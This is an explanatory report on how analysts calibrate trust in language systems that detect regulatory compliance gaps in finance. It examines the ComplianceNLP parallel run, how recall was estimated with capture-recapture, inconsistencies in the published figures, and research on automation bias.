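# Trust calibration and distribution-shift monitoring for language systems in financial compliance

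## What compliance language systems do, and the terms needed to judge them

Compliance language systems are software that extracts the duties financial regulations place on a firm and compares them with the firm's internal policies. Banks and other regulated firms use them to find compliance gaps, which are duties that their policies meet only in part or not at all. An analyst decides whether to accept, check or reject each finding. This arrangement works only if the analyst's trust in the system roughly matches its accuracy and the firm notices when new kinds of regulatory text reduce that accuracy. Matching trust to accuracy is called trust calibration, and watching for such changes in the text is called distribution-shift monitoring.

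The analysts count as compliance officers in US statistics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers*, the occupation had about 436,400 jobs in the United States in 2025, some 12% of them in finance and insurance. Compliance officers write policies, run audits, train staff and investigate possible violations. They also have to keep up with rule changes, which is the part of the job that firms now try to automate.

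A regulatory update is any publication in which an authority makes, amends or explains a rule. Estimates of their number vary greatly depending on what is counted. Vixio, a vendor of regulatory intelligence, monitored 249,604 updates worldwide over most of 2025, of which 2,554 concerned banking and 810 required action. Individual firms usually follow far fewer. FinTech Global's *CUBE turns regulatory overload into an AI advantage* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey by CUBE, another vendor, 82% of firms monitored between 26 and 100 developments a month, and 45% said that fewer than half required action. Both companies sell tools for filtering updates, so they benefit if the problem looks large. Still, both sets of figures indicate that analysts spend much of their reading time on material that requires no action.

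Firms have to keep up with the reading because supervisors assess how banks respond to change. Under the OCC's *Compliance Management Systems* (2018), a handbook for the examiners of US national banks, a bank's board and management should respond to changes "in a timely and satisfactory manner". US supervisors have also included a bank's handling of change in its consumer compliance rating since they revised the rating system in 2016, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Promoting Effective Change Management*.

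### One update, from text to gap report

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *ComplianceNLP*, give the fullest published account of a compliance language system in use. They built the system, and an unnamed financial institution used it in a four-month parallel run, in which the system and the existing manual process handled the same material. It covers the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the EU's MiFID II directive on investment services, and Basel III, the international standards for bank capital and liquidity. These three sources produce about half of each year's regulatory updates. The system handles only English text.

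One of their worked examples concerns client suitability. Article 25(2) of MiFID II, as published by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, applies to a firm "when providing investment advice or portfolio management". The firm must obtain information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and investment objectives (including risk tolerance), so that it can recommend products that suit the client.

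As a first step, the system collects new documents from public regulatory feeds every night and adds their provisions to a knowledge graph, a database whose links record which provisions amend, replace or refer to others. The graph holds 12,847 provisions.

The next step is extraction. LEGAL-BERT, a language model trained on legal text, labels the entities in each sentence, classifies the sentence as an obligation, permission, prohibition or recommendation, and resolves references to other provisions. For Article 25(2), the resulting record lists an investment firm as the party with the duty, obtaining information on knowledge, experience, financial situation and objectives as the action, and providing advice or portfolio management as the condition. The word "shall" marks the provision as an obligation. The record also links to Article 25(3), on services without advice, and to Articles 54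 to 56 of a more detailed EU regulation. Those articles, which UK law reproduces in *SECTION 3 Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, require a firm to learn enough to understand the essential facts about its client. The record omits the ability to bear losses and risk tolerance, which the law includes, so a policy that lacked either might still look like a good match.

The system then retrieves related provisions. It scores each candidate passage *d* against the query *q* by a weighted sum,

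s(q, d) = 0.7 × similarity of meaning + 0.3 × overlap of words,

and keeps the best five. It reorders those five with a second sum, which gives 0.3 of the weight to closeness in the knowledge graph and the remaining 0.7 to the first score. In the suitability example the reordering promoted two passages from the detailed regulation that had stood fourth and fifth, and displaced two loosely related provisions of the older MiFID I. When Guo and colleagues removed the graph step in testing, gap detection suffered more than when they removed any other component.

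The system then computes an alignment score for each pair of duty and internal policy clause. It multiplies their similarity in meaning by a factor that allows for different names for the same thing, such as "credit institution" and "bank". The best match for Article 25(2) was the institution's policy 4.3, on taking on new clients, with a score of 0.52. If the best match scores below a set threshold, the system flags a potential gap. A second language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, then classifies the case as compliant, a partial gap or a full gap and drafts a report.

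The report in this case described a partial gap of major severity. Policy 4.3 required staff to collect a client's financial situation and objectives at the outset, but not to reassess knowledge and experience at each advisory interaction. The policy also did not mention the detailed procedures in Articles 54 to 56. The report recommended adding periodic reassessment. A separate checking model, MiniCheck, compared the report's three sentences with the source provisions and found support for all of them. The analyst confirmed the gap and sent it to the policy review committee.

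Article 25(2) ties the duty to the moment of giving advice but does not expressly mention reassessment at each interaction. Saying that it requires such reassessment is an interpretation, perhaps a sensible one. A model that compares sentences with their sources does not settle whether that interpretation is right, so this was for the analyst to judge.

Few compliance departments have automated this whole chain. White & Case's *2025 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025) found that those using AI mainly use it to summarize and review documents and to help with risk assessments and regulatory updates. Researchers have also tried language models on related tasks. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) sort money-laundering alerts into those to dismiss, monitor or escalate, using synthetic data. In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification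 in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025) check financial reports against accounting standards. *FinGuard* (2026) presents a model that detects chatbot exchanges that break financial rules.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

Suppose that a system compares 1,000 duties with a firm's policies, and that 100 of them are real gaps. The system gives each duty a gap score between 0 and 1, higher where a gap seems more likely, and flags every duty that scores at or above a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold. The invented counts below compare two thresholds.

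| Threshold | Duties flagged | Real gaps among them | False alerts | Gaps missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 28 | 90% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 90% |

Precision is the share of flagged gaps that are real, which is 72 of 80 at the higher threshold. Recall is the share of real gaps that the system flags, or 72 of 100 at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold catches 18 more gaps but also produces 22 more false alerts. The percentage of correct answers is of little use here, because a system that flagged nothing would be correct on 900 of 1,000 duties.

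Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the table, F1 is 0.80 at the higher threshold and 0.82 at the lower, although precision and recall are very different at the two thresholds. In the tests of ComplianceNLP, changing the threshold for full gaps raised recall from 79.8% to 91.2% and lowered precision from 83.2% to 72.8%, but F1 only fell from 81.5 to 81.0. Guo and colleagues chose the setting with higher recall for the parallel run.

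But their description of that choice contradicts itself. A high alignment score means that the policy matches the duty, the reverse of the gap score in the table, and the system flags duties that score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 in testing to 0.45 in deployment should therefore produce fewer flags and lower recall, yet the reported recall rose. The suitability example scored 0.52, which is below 0.6 but not below 0.45, so the deployed rule, as written, would have missed a gap that the analyst confirmed. The deployed software may apply its threshold to some other score, but Guo and colleagues don't describe one.

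The preference for recall is easier to explain. A false alert takes up an analyst's time. If each one took 15 minutes to dismiss, about as long as analysts in the parallel run eventually spent on a whole update, the 22 extra false alerts in the table would take five and a half hours. A missed gap can leave the firm in breach of a rule without knowing it, and the OCC lists enforcement actions, civil money penalties and payments to customers among the possible consequences. Analysts can also correct a false alert when they review it, but a missed gap is harder to find because no alert points to it.

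Analysts seem to feel this difference strongly. Guo and colleagues write that a single missed gap "eroded confidence significantly", which they attribute to the whole institution bearing the risk. This is their impression as builders, and they report no measurement of it, though it fits the costs. It does not justify lowering a firm's threshold without limit, because false alerts can pile up. In money-laundering controls, Torres and colleagues describe queues so full of false alerts that investigators may reach the risky cases late or miss them.

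### Trust, reliance and the two senses of calibration

Trust is an analyst's belief or attitude about how dependable the system is. Reliance is whether the analyst accepts, checks or rejects an output. The two often go together, but an analyst who doubts the system may accept a finding because a deadline is near, and one who trusts it may still check because the rules require it. The institution in the parallel run, for example, required human review of every Basel III document. A firm can observe reliance in its logs but has to ask people about trust. Guo and colleagues write about trust, but their figures mostly concern reliance, such as the share of outputs that analysts checked again from the source.

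Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting or needlessly redoing correct ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, is a common cause of over-reliance.

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field, one about people's trust and one about numbers. A person's trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. In tests of ComplianceNLP, the cited provisions supported 97.1% of outputs for duties without cross-references, but 84.6% for duties with three or more. An analyst who trusted both kinds of output equally would check the first kind too much or the second too little, even if that level of trust suited the system's overall accuracy.

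Confidence scores indicate how likely a system's outputs are to be right. A system has calibrated confidence when these scores match observed accuracy, so that about 80% of outputs scored 0.8 are right. In the suitability example, the system gave 0.97 to its label for the investment firm, 0.94 to its reading of "shall" as an obligation, and 0.91 and 0.88 to the two cross-references. If those scores were calibrated and the errors independent, the chance that all four outputs were right would be the product of the scores, about 73%. The alignment score of 0.52 measures how closely a policy resembles a duty, so it is not a probability of being right.

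Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. A system may produce accurate confidence scores that analysts ignore. Analysts may also learn from experience that a system is less reliable on Basel III and check its work there more closely, even though its confidence scores are too high throughout.

A firm's calibration holds for the text it has seen so far. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data the system now receives. It can occur, for example, when a regulator adopts a drafting style that was rare in the training examples.

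To find out whether such a shift has harmed accuracy, a firm needs labels, which are the correct answers for individual cases. Most of them come from analysts' decisions. The precision of about 91% that Guo and colleagues report for the parallel run, for example, is the share of flagged gaps that analysts confirmed. Analysts who trust the system too much can therefore hide a decline by confirming false alerts. At the lower threshold in the table, 90 of 120 flagged gaps were real. If a new style of drafting cut the 90 to 72, true precision would drop from 75% to 60%. But if the analysts, used to a system that is usually right, also confirmed 18 of the 48 false alerts, the precision in the firm's records would stay at 75%. Missed gaps are even harder to detect, because no analyst labels them unless someone examines the same regulation independently, as the manual team does in a parallel run.

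## How a parallel run measures accuracy

In a parallel run, the system and the manual process each list the compliance gaps they find for the same updates, and a firm can compare the lists to count the real gaps that the system missed.

A parallel run also tests all the system's steps together on live material. In the main laboratory test by Guo and colleagues, the gap-detection step used duties that experts had already extracted and reached an F1 of 87.7. When the system had to extract the duties itself, from 150 documents not used in its training, extraction errors carried over into gap detection in 12.3% of cases and F1 fell to 83.4.

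### The design

Once each process has produced its list of gaps, someone matches the lists, since two reviewers may describe the same gap in different words. Analysts decide which gaps are real and log each disagreement. Abrigo's *What is parallel testing*, a software vendor's guide for banks replacing one system with another, advises teams to review every difference between the two outputs and document why it exists, how it affects risk coverage and whether it is acceptable.

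People make the decisions throughout a parallel run. In the ComplianceNLP run, 12 analysts in three regulatory teams reviewed every output, and the builders used the logged disagreements to improve the system. The builders retrained it twice during the four-month run, so the results cover several versions of the software.

Shadow mode is a similar arrangement in which the people doing the work never see the new system's output. In Scale AI's *Model Best Practices*, shadow deployment means running two models at once and sending the second model's results only to the developers. Guo and colleagues instead use "shadow deployment" for a planned later phase in which the system would handle some low-severity findings with more autonomy.

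Champion-challenger testing compares the current decision method, the champion, with a variation on it, the challenger. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* describes running both on real cases, with the challenger handling only a small subset. This suits credit decisions, because a lender can later compare repayment in the two groups. It suits gap detection less well, because a missed gap may have no visible result for years, and if only one method reads each update, the firm has no second list of gaps to check against.

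Shadow mode has an important advantage over a parallel run for measuring recall, because analysts who can't see the system's output can't copy from it. Their list therefore remains an independent check. In a parallel run, analysts can learn how the system behaves, but their list is somewhat less independent.

### What happened in the ComplianceNLP run

The run lasted from October 2025 to January 2026 and covered 9,847 updates. The system flagged 1,243 potential gaps and analysts confirmed 1,127 of them, a precision of 90.7%. The manual process caught 47 gaps that the system missed. The system flagged 31 potential gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged, and analysts confirmed 24 of them. If the manual process found all of the system's other confirmed gaps, the two processes had 1,103 in common.

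| | Manual process found the gap | Manual process did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged the gap | 1,103 | 24 | 1,127 |
| System did not | 47 | unknown | unknown |

Guo and colleagues estimate recall by dividing the number of gaps the system caught by the number that either the system or the manual process caught, which gives 1,127 / (1,127 + 47), or 96.0%. The manual process found 1,150 gaps by the same counts, slightly more than the system.

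The monthly figures improved steadily.

| Month | Precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 89.9% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 97.3% |

If the gaps were spread evenly over the run, the rise in recall means that the system missed about 17 gaps in the first month and about 8 in the last. The system may have improved, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of easy and hard updates may have changed, or that analysts may have adapted to the system. Precision rises if analysts confirm flags more readily, and estimated recall rises if they search less thoroughly on their own and so catch fewer of the system's misses.

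Most of the 47 known misses were in difficult material, with 23 in chains of amendments to Basel III and 14 in implied duties in MiFID II. Of all 47, 3 were critical, 11 major, 19 moderate and 14 minor. Guo and colleagues don't break down the gaps that the system caught by severity, so it is unclear whether it was better or worse at finding serious gaps than less serious ones.

The system did better in the parallel run than in the laboratory test, with an average F1 across the three classes (compliant, partial gap and full gap) of 91.7 compared with 86.1. Guo and colleagues say this is because gaps in real work tend to involve more explicit language. That may be right, but the analysts also judged each case after the system had given its answer, which may account for some of their agreement with it.

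### Estimating the gaps that both processes missed

The 96.0% figure leaves out any gap that neither process found. Capture-recapture is a standard statistical method for estimating such unseen cases. Ecologists developed it to count wildlife. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group are marked, the first catch probably took about half of the population. Software inspection is closer to compliance review. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues used the method to estimate the software defects that remain after an inspection, treating the defects that each inspector found as one catch.

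With two lists, the calculation is short. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used it to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. If *a* cases are on both lists, *b* only on the first and *c* only on the second, the estimated number on neither is

x = b × c / a.

For the parallel run, this gives 24 × 47 / 1,103, or about one gap. The total would then be about 1,175 gaps, and the system's recall would be 95.9%, almost the same as the published figure. Treating the manual list as a sample of all gaps gives the same recall, since the system flagged 1,103 of the 1,150 gaps on that list.

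The formula assumes that the two processes err independently, so that the system is equally likely to flag gaps the manual process found and gaps it missed. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to relax this assumption with an odds ratio. In a parallel run, this ratio is the odds that the system flags a gap the manual process found, divided by the odds that it flags one the manual process missed. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. The number of unseen gaps is the estimate under independence multiplied by the odds ratio.

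| Odds ratio | Gaps that both missed | System's recall | Share of manual misses that the system flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 10 | 95.2% | 70% |
| 50 | 51 | 92.0% | 32% |
| 100 | 102 | 88.3% | 19% |

With an odds ratio of 50, the system would flag about a third of the gaps that trained analysts overlooked, as the last column shows. Though the ratio sounds extreme, that share is not an absurd guess for a system whose known misses are mostly in difficult text. The 96% in the top row seems harder to believe. The run's data can't show which row is right, because every row fits the three known counts exactly. Sun and colleagues point out that the unseen number can take any value unless the analyst adds an assumption from outside the data.

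Guo and colleagues recognize that both processes may share blind spots, and they offer a sensitivity analysis. They calculate that the system's recall falls only to 95.8% if the manual process has a recall of 95%, and to 95.6% if the manual process has a recall of 90%. These results come from dividing the 47 known misses by 0.95 or 0.90. That calculation assumes that the manual process is as good at finding the system's misses as it is at finding any other gap, which would not be true if the two processes share blind spots.

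It also conflicts with the run's counts. A manual process that missed 5% of all gaps, independently of the system, would have missed about 56 of the 1,127 gaps the system found, but this one missed 24. If the manual process found 1,150 gaps and these were 95% of the total, there were about 1,211 gaps, both processes missed 37 of them, and the system's recall was 93.1%. If manual recall was 90%, both processes missed 104 gaps and the system's recall was 88.2%.

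### Why shared blind spots are likely

Two lists can depend on each other for two reasons, according to *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014). Information may pass between them, or some cases may be harder to record on both lists, even if the two recording processes never communicate.

Suppose a set of updates contains 1,000 plainly worded gaps and 100 implied ones, and each process finds 98% of the plainly worded gaps and 40% of the implied ones. Working separately, they would both find about 976 gaps, each would find about 44 that the other missed, and both would miss about 36. The formula would estimate only two unseen gaps, because the many easy cases make the lists agree so closely. The system's apparent recall would be 95.9%, while its true recall would be 92.7%.

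Some evidence suggests that the system makes mistakes on the same kinds of text that people find difficult. Of the 17 full gaps that the system missed in laboratory testing, 35% involved implied duties and 29% required following three or more cross-references. The experts who labelled the regulatory sentences for Guo and colleagues also agreed least about cross-references, and their disagreements arose mostly when the text referred to another provision without citing it. The system learned from their labels, so it may repeat some of their oversights.

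Academic literature screening, a different kind of text work, provides similar evidence. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), people and language models screened the same records for a research review. All nine screening outputs kept 84 of the 316 records later verified as eligible. Seven other eligible records each appeared in only one output, always a human reviewer's, so no language-model output added an eligible record that all the others had missed. The study could not count eligible records that every workflow missed, because nobody verified those, and the ComplianceNLP run has the same limitation.

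Information may also have passed between the two lists in the run, since Guo and colleagues don't describe any separation between the analysts who reviewed the system's output and those who compiled the manual list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports that the hospital practitioners who code a diagnosis in one French database are often also responsible for reporting the case to others. This makes the lists agree more than independent lists would, so capture-recapture gives too low a total.

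Some of their figures suggest that the separation was incomplete. If the 31 flags mentioned above were the only ones that the system alone raised, the manual process also raised the other 1,212, including 109 of the 116 that analysts eventually rejected. Two separate readings would rarely produce nearly all the same false alerts.

The reported costs are also odd. Guo and colleagues put analyst costs at $45,000 a month for the manual process alone and $37,000 during the run. Costs should have risen if analysts continued the full manual process and also reviewed the system's output. If the institution had instead cut back on manual reading, analysts should have missed many of the gaps the system flagged, but they missed only 24. The figures would be consistent if analysts compiled part of the manual list while looking at the system's output, though this is an inference and there may be another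 explanation.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the system's confidence was related to how hard the gaps were to detect manually. They report a weak correlation of 0.18 across the 47 gaps the system missed, with a p-value of 0.07, but a correlation of that size in 47 cases gives a p-value of about 0.23. More importantly, the manual process caught all 47 gaps, so this sample can't show how many gaps both processes missed.

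Errors can also make the estimate too high. If the person comparing the lists fails to notice that two descriptions refer to the same gap, they count one shared gap as two separate ones, and the formula overestimates the number of unseen gaps. Ecologists have the same problem when errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody ever catches again.

A random sample would provide a better check. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a design that adds a random sample to an existing list. Random selection makes the sample independent of the list, even if the list is unrepresentative. They apply the method to breast cancer recurrences around Atlanta, where staff reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

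A bank could do the same with regulatory updates. Experts who had seen neither list would read a random sample in full, and the bank would divide the number of new gaps they found by the fraction of updates sampled to estimate how many gaps both lists missed. Suppose they read 5% of the 9,847 updates and found three new gaps. The estimate would be 3 / 0.05, or 60 unseen gaps, and the system's recall would be about 91%. With so few new gaps, though, the standard error would be about 34, so the true number could be anywhere from a handful to about 125. Reading the sample would take nearly 400 hours at the manual speed that Guo and colleagues report. The experts would also have to find every gap in the updates they read, which may be hard to ensure for implied duties.

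### Two inconsistencies in the published results

It is unclear which threshold the run used, because the stated rule is contradictory: under it, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.45 would reduce recall. The number of false alerts adds to the doubt. Guo and colleagues estimate 1.3 false alerts a day at 0.6 and 3.7 at 0.45. The run, supposedly at 0.45, produced 116 over a period with 88 weekdays, or 1.3 per weekday. A rate of 3.7 per weekday would have produced about 325. The match with the estimate for 0.6 may be a coincidence, but a firm that wanted to copy the deployed setting could not be sure what it was.

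The laboratory results for the 0.45 threshold have a separate problem. The test set contains 423 duty-policy pairs, each belonging to one of three classes. If the system gives each pair a single label, every pair it leaves out of the correct class is wrongly added to another. Total false negatives across the three classes should therefore equal total false positives, apart from rounding. Both totals can be calculated from the published precision and recall, using the averages to derive the values for partial gaps.

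| True class | Pairs | Lost at 0.6 | Wrongly added at 0.6 | Lost at 0.45 | Wrongly added at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 210 | 12 | 17 | 7 | 27 |
| Partial gap | 128 | 23 | 18 | 16 | 31 |
| Full gap | 85 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 29 |
| Total | 423 | 52 | 49 | 30 | 87 |

The totals nearly match at a threshold of 0.6 but differ by 57 pairs at 0.45, far too many for rounding to explain. If the recall figures were correct, changing the threshold would also have raised the share of correctly labelled pairs from about 88% to 93%. That would be surprising, since changing a threshold usually reduces one kind of error while increasing another.

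Some of the published precision or recall figures for 0.45 must therefore be wrong, unless the system gave some pairs more than one label. This affects the claim that the deployed setting finds 91.2% of full gaps in testing, but not the 96.0% estimate, which comes from the counts in the run.

### Speed, and results at a second bank

During the run, Guo and colleagues also ran a user study with the 12 analysts. Each analyst handled eight updates both manually and with the system's help, for 96 updates in all, and the order of the two methods varied. The average time was 47 minutes manually and 12 with the system. Analysts reached the same determination with both methods in 89 of the 96 updates. Guo and colleagues don't say which determination was right in the other seven, so the study measures speed and agreement more than accuracy.

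The analysts knew when they were using the system, which may have made them work faster or check more carefully than usual. If each analyst handled the same update twice, as the description suggests, remembering the first answer would have made the two determinations more likely to match. Varying the order makes the comparison of times fairer, but it doesn't remove this effect on agreement.

The reported times in everyday work are not entirely consistent. Guo and colleagues say the time settled at 15 minutes per update after the study, a gain of 3.1 times. Elsewhere they report 22 minutes in the first month, when analysts were still rechecking most outputs, and 12 in the fourth. Even 22 minutes is less than half the manual time. The gain also depends on how much analysts check, so a faster review is not necessarily better.

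To see whether the system would work elsewhere, Guo and colleagues tested it in the laboratory on 87 pairs of duties and policies from a European bank, but did not do a parallel run there. The bank organized its policies by business function and used different names for many things. Without adjustment, F1 was 84.1, compared with 87.7 at the first institution. It rose to 86.3 after the builders adapted the matching step with 50 examples from the new bank.

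These results are encouraging but imprecise. Only 18 of the 87 pairs were full gaps, so a single additional miss would lower recall for that class by more than five percentage points. Guo and colleagues don't say whether the 50 examples came from the same 87 pairs. If so, the improvement partly reflects testing on material the system had already seen. In a related experiment that artificially altered the first institution's policies, F1 fell by 3.2 points after moderate changes and by 6.8 after aggressive ones, while the extraction of duties was unaffected. A firm that adopts such a system should therefore expect to adapt mostly the step that matches duties to its own policies.

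The laboratory comparison with other models is out of date. ComplianceNLP's F1 of 87.7 was 3.5 points above that of GPT-4o with the same basic retrieval method, and further above GPT-4's. OpenAI released those models in 2023 and 2024 and has since superseded them, so a bank choosing a system today can learn little from the comparison about whether a specialized system would still outperform a current general-purpose model.

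## How analysts come to trust or distrust the system

In the first month of the parallel run, analysts rechecked 78% of the system's outputs against the source. By the fourth month they rechecked only 23%, mostly severe findings and those involving more than one regulatory framework. Guo and colleagues describe this change as growing trust, but it could also be a sign of complacency, since people's trust in a machine depends only partly on its accuracy.

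### What trust is based on

Early research on trust in machines dealt with equipment such as autopilots and industrial controls. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of using automation badly, misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (under-reliance). *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarizes this research, notes that false alarms often cause disuse. Lee and See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust should match a machine's reliability. In their account, people base trust on the machine's performance, the process by which it works and the purpose its designers intended.

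For a compliance analyst, performance is the system's record of right and wrong findings. Process is how it compares a duty with a policy, which also determines where it is likely to fail. Purpose includes why the firm wants the system, which may have been a sensitive subject at the institution in the parallel run. Guo and colleagues' plan reduces analyst costs from $37,000 a month to $9,000 in the final phase, although the institution has promised to move staff to other compliance work instead of cutting jobs. An analyst who doubted that promise might resist even an accurate system.

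Later researchers added influences outside the system, such as people's attitudes before they first use it, their confidence in their own judgement, and their accountability for mistakes. They also began to study decisions on individual cases rather than overall trust. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, note that people who report more trust in a system don't necessarily rely on it more appropriately.

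Many finance professionals are wary of AI before they use it at work. ICAS (2026), the professional body for Scottish chartered accountants, reported that 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could make errors or reach wrong decisions. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues tested whether auditors treat evidence differently when it comes from AI. Their earlier working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details of the experiment.

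In one experiment, 170 experienced audit staff reviewed a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All participants saw the same evidence, but some were told that it came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from its AI system. The bank's method also varied. In one version the bank applied market data systematically, and in the other it left valuations to its staff's judgement. The participants then proposed a correction to the bank's figures.

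| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Average correction when the bank's method was systematic | Average correction when the bank relied on staff judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.8 million | $22.1 million |
| AI system | $11.2 million | $19.9 million |

Auditors whose evidence came from AI proposed little more than half the correction that the others did when the bank's method was systematic, but the source of the evidence made little difference when the bank relied on staff judgement. The auditors seem to have discounted the AI mainly when the bank had a credible-looking argument.

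This pattern is statistically fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who gave wrong answers to questions about the case, and including them raises the p-value from 0.02 to 0.16. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so most were reacting to the idea of an AI system. Auditors with more AI experience may respond differently. If the pattern holds in compliance, an analyst might dismiss a flagged gap because the internal policy looks thorough, but this is an extrapolation from auditing.

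Beliefs about how a system works also affect how much people rely on it. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, told some auditors that their firm's valuation algorithm learned from new data and told others that it was static. When the economic outlook was uncertain, auditors gave more weight to the learning algorithm. A second experiment, in which participants acted as accounting managers, had the same result. The preference is reasonable, but the auditors knew the algorithm only from a description. A firm that tells its analysts it has just retrained the system may raise their trust whether or not the retraining worked.

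Information about the system's reasoning is more useful when it concerns the case at hand. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. These evaluators did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than the others did, but they were more often right when they disagreed, because they could notice when factors seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions.

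### Losing trust after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people predicting students' performance preferred their own or another person's predictions to an algorithm's, even after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate. They also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake, as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju recount in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). One explanation is that people expect a machine to be perfect, so they treat any error as a sign that it is faulty.

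He and colleagues also describe research by Logg and colleagues that found the opposite. People gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, although experts were more inclined to discount the algorithm's advice. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output. Analysts in a parallel run can modify every finding, so they may be more forgiving than the participants in the original experiments.

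The type of decision also matters. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that a record of being usually, but not always, right increases people's reliance on a human advisor more than on an algorithm. This difference is larger for financial reporting decisions than for decisions about running the business. Compliance is probably closer to reporting, since supervisors and auditors may later ask an analyst to justify a decision.

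This may help explain why a single missed gap damaged confidence in ComplianceNLP. Guo and colleagues concluded that analysts care more about recall than F1. They do not report which gap was missed, how far confidence fell or how long it took to recover.

At the estimated recall of 96%, the system misses about one gap in 25. If spread evenly, the 47 known misses come to about four for each of the 12 analysts over four months. One ordinary miss was therefore no evidence that the system was less reliable than its builders reported. A critical miss, or several misses in the same kind of text, would have been a better reason to check more.

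Analysts rechecked far fewer outputs at the end of the run than at the start, so the re-verification rate shows no lasting loss of confidence. The damage to their trust may have been brief or limited to a few people, or it may have affected behaviour that the rate does not capture. Rechecking an output can reveal a gap that the system wrongly classified as compliant, but not a duty that the system never extracted. An analyst worried about such omissions would have to read the full regulation, and the rate does not count that reading.

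### Accepting too much when errors are rare

*Trusting the Tool* attributes two kinds of error to automation bias. People may follow wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In compliance, an analyst who makes the first error confirms a false alert, and one who makes the second misses a gap that the system also missed.

People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research on aviation, medicine and the military, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

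Automation bias can grow as a system improves, because analysts find fewer errors when they check its output. During the parallel run, analysts rejected 116 flags, or about 10 each, which is one per analyst every nine working days. A reviewer who sees errors that rarely gets little practice recognizing them and is seldom rewarded for looking.

If less checking explains the whole reported drop in review time, from 22 minutes per update in the first month to 12 in the fourth, a full recheck took roughly 18 minutes and the rest of the review about eight. An analyst would then have spent about two and a half hours rechecking flagged gaps for every false alert found at the first month's precision of 88.2%, and about four hours at the fourth month's 92.4%. Given these figures, checking less is sensible, but it becomes automation bias when analysts stop checking cases where an error is still likely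 or would be serious.

Generated text may make omissions particularly easy to overlook. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked members of the public to plan events such as a staff retreat. In one study, 200 people could ask for an AI-generated plan, and in another, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive one or not. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan. People who used the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step. In the randomized study, receiving advice also raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. Event planning is very different from regulatory analysis, but an analyst could similarly overlook a duty missing from a fluent gap report.

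### Both failures in one team

An analyst who has seen the system miss a critical Basel III gap may reread every Basel III document, while a colleague who has never seen a serious error may confirm findings after only a brief look. The same analyst can also do both, depending on the text. Some extra scrutiny of Basel III would be justified, since in laboratory tests by Guo and colleagues, the system's F1 for resolving cross-references was 81.2 on Basel III and 89.7 on SEC text. But an analyst whose trust depends on one memorable error may misjudge which texts need close checking.

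Team averages hide this problem. If six of 12 analysts recheck everything, the other six recheck nothing, and all have the same workload, the team's re-verification rate is 50%. A manager might mistake that for moderate caution, although half the team is redoing correct work and the other half would let every error through.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, provide some field evidence on what makes human review more or less useful. They studied a Chinese small-business lender where an AI model recommends whether to lend and on what terms, and a loan officer then interviews the applicant and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the officers' decisions were on average more profitable than the AI's recommendations would have been. Officers added more value when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's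 family would help with repayment.

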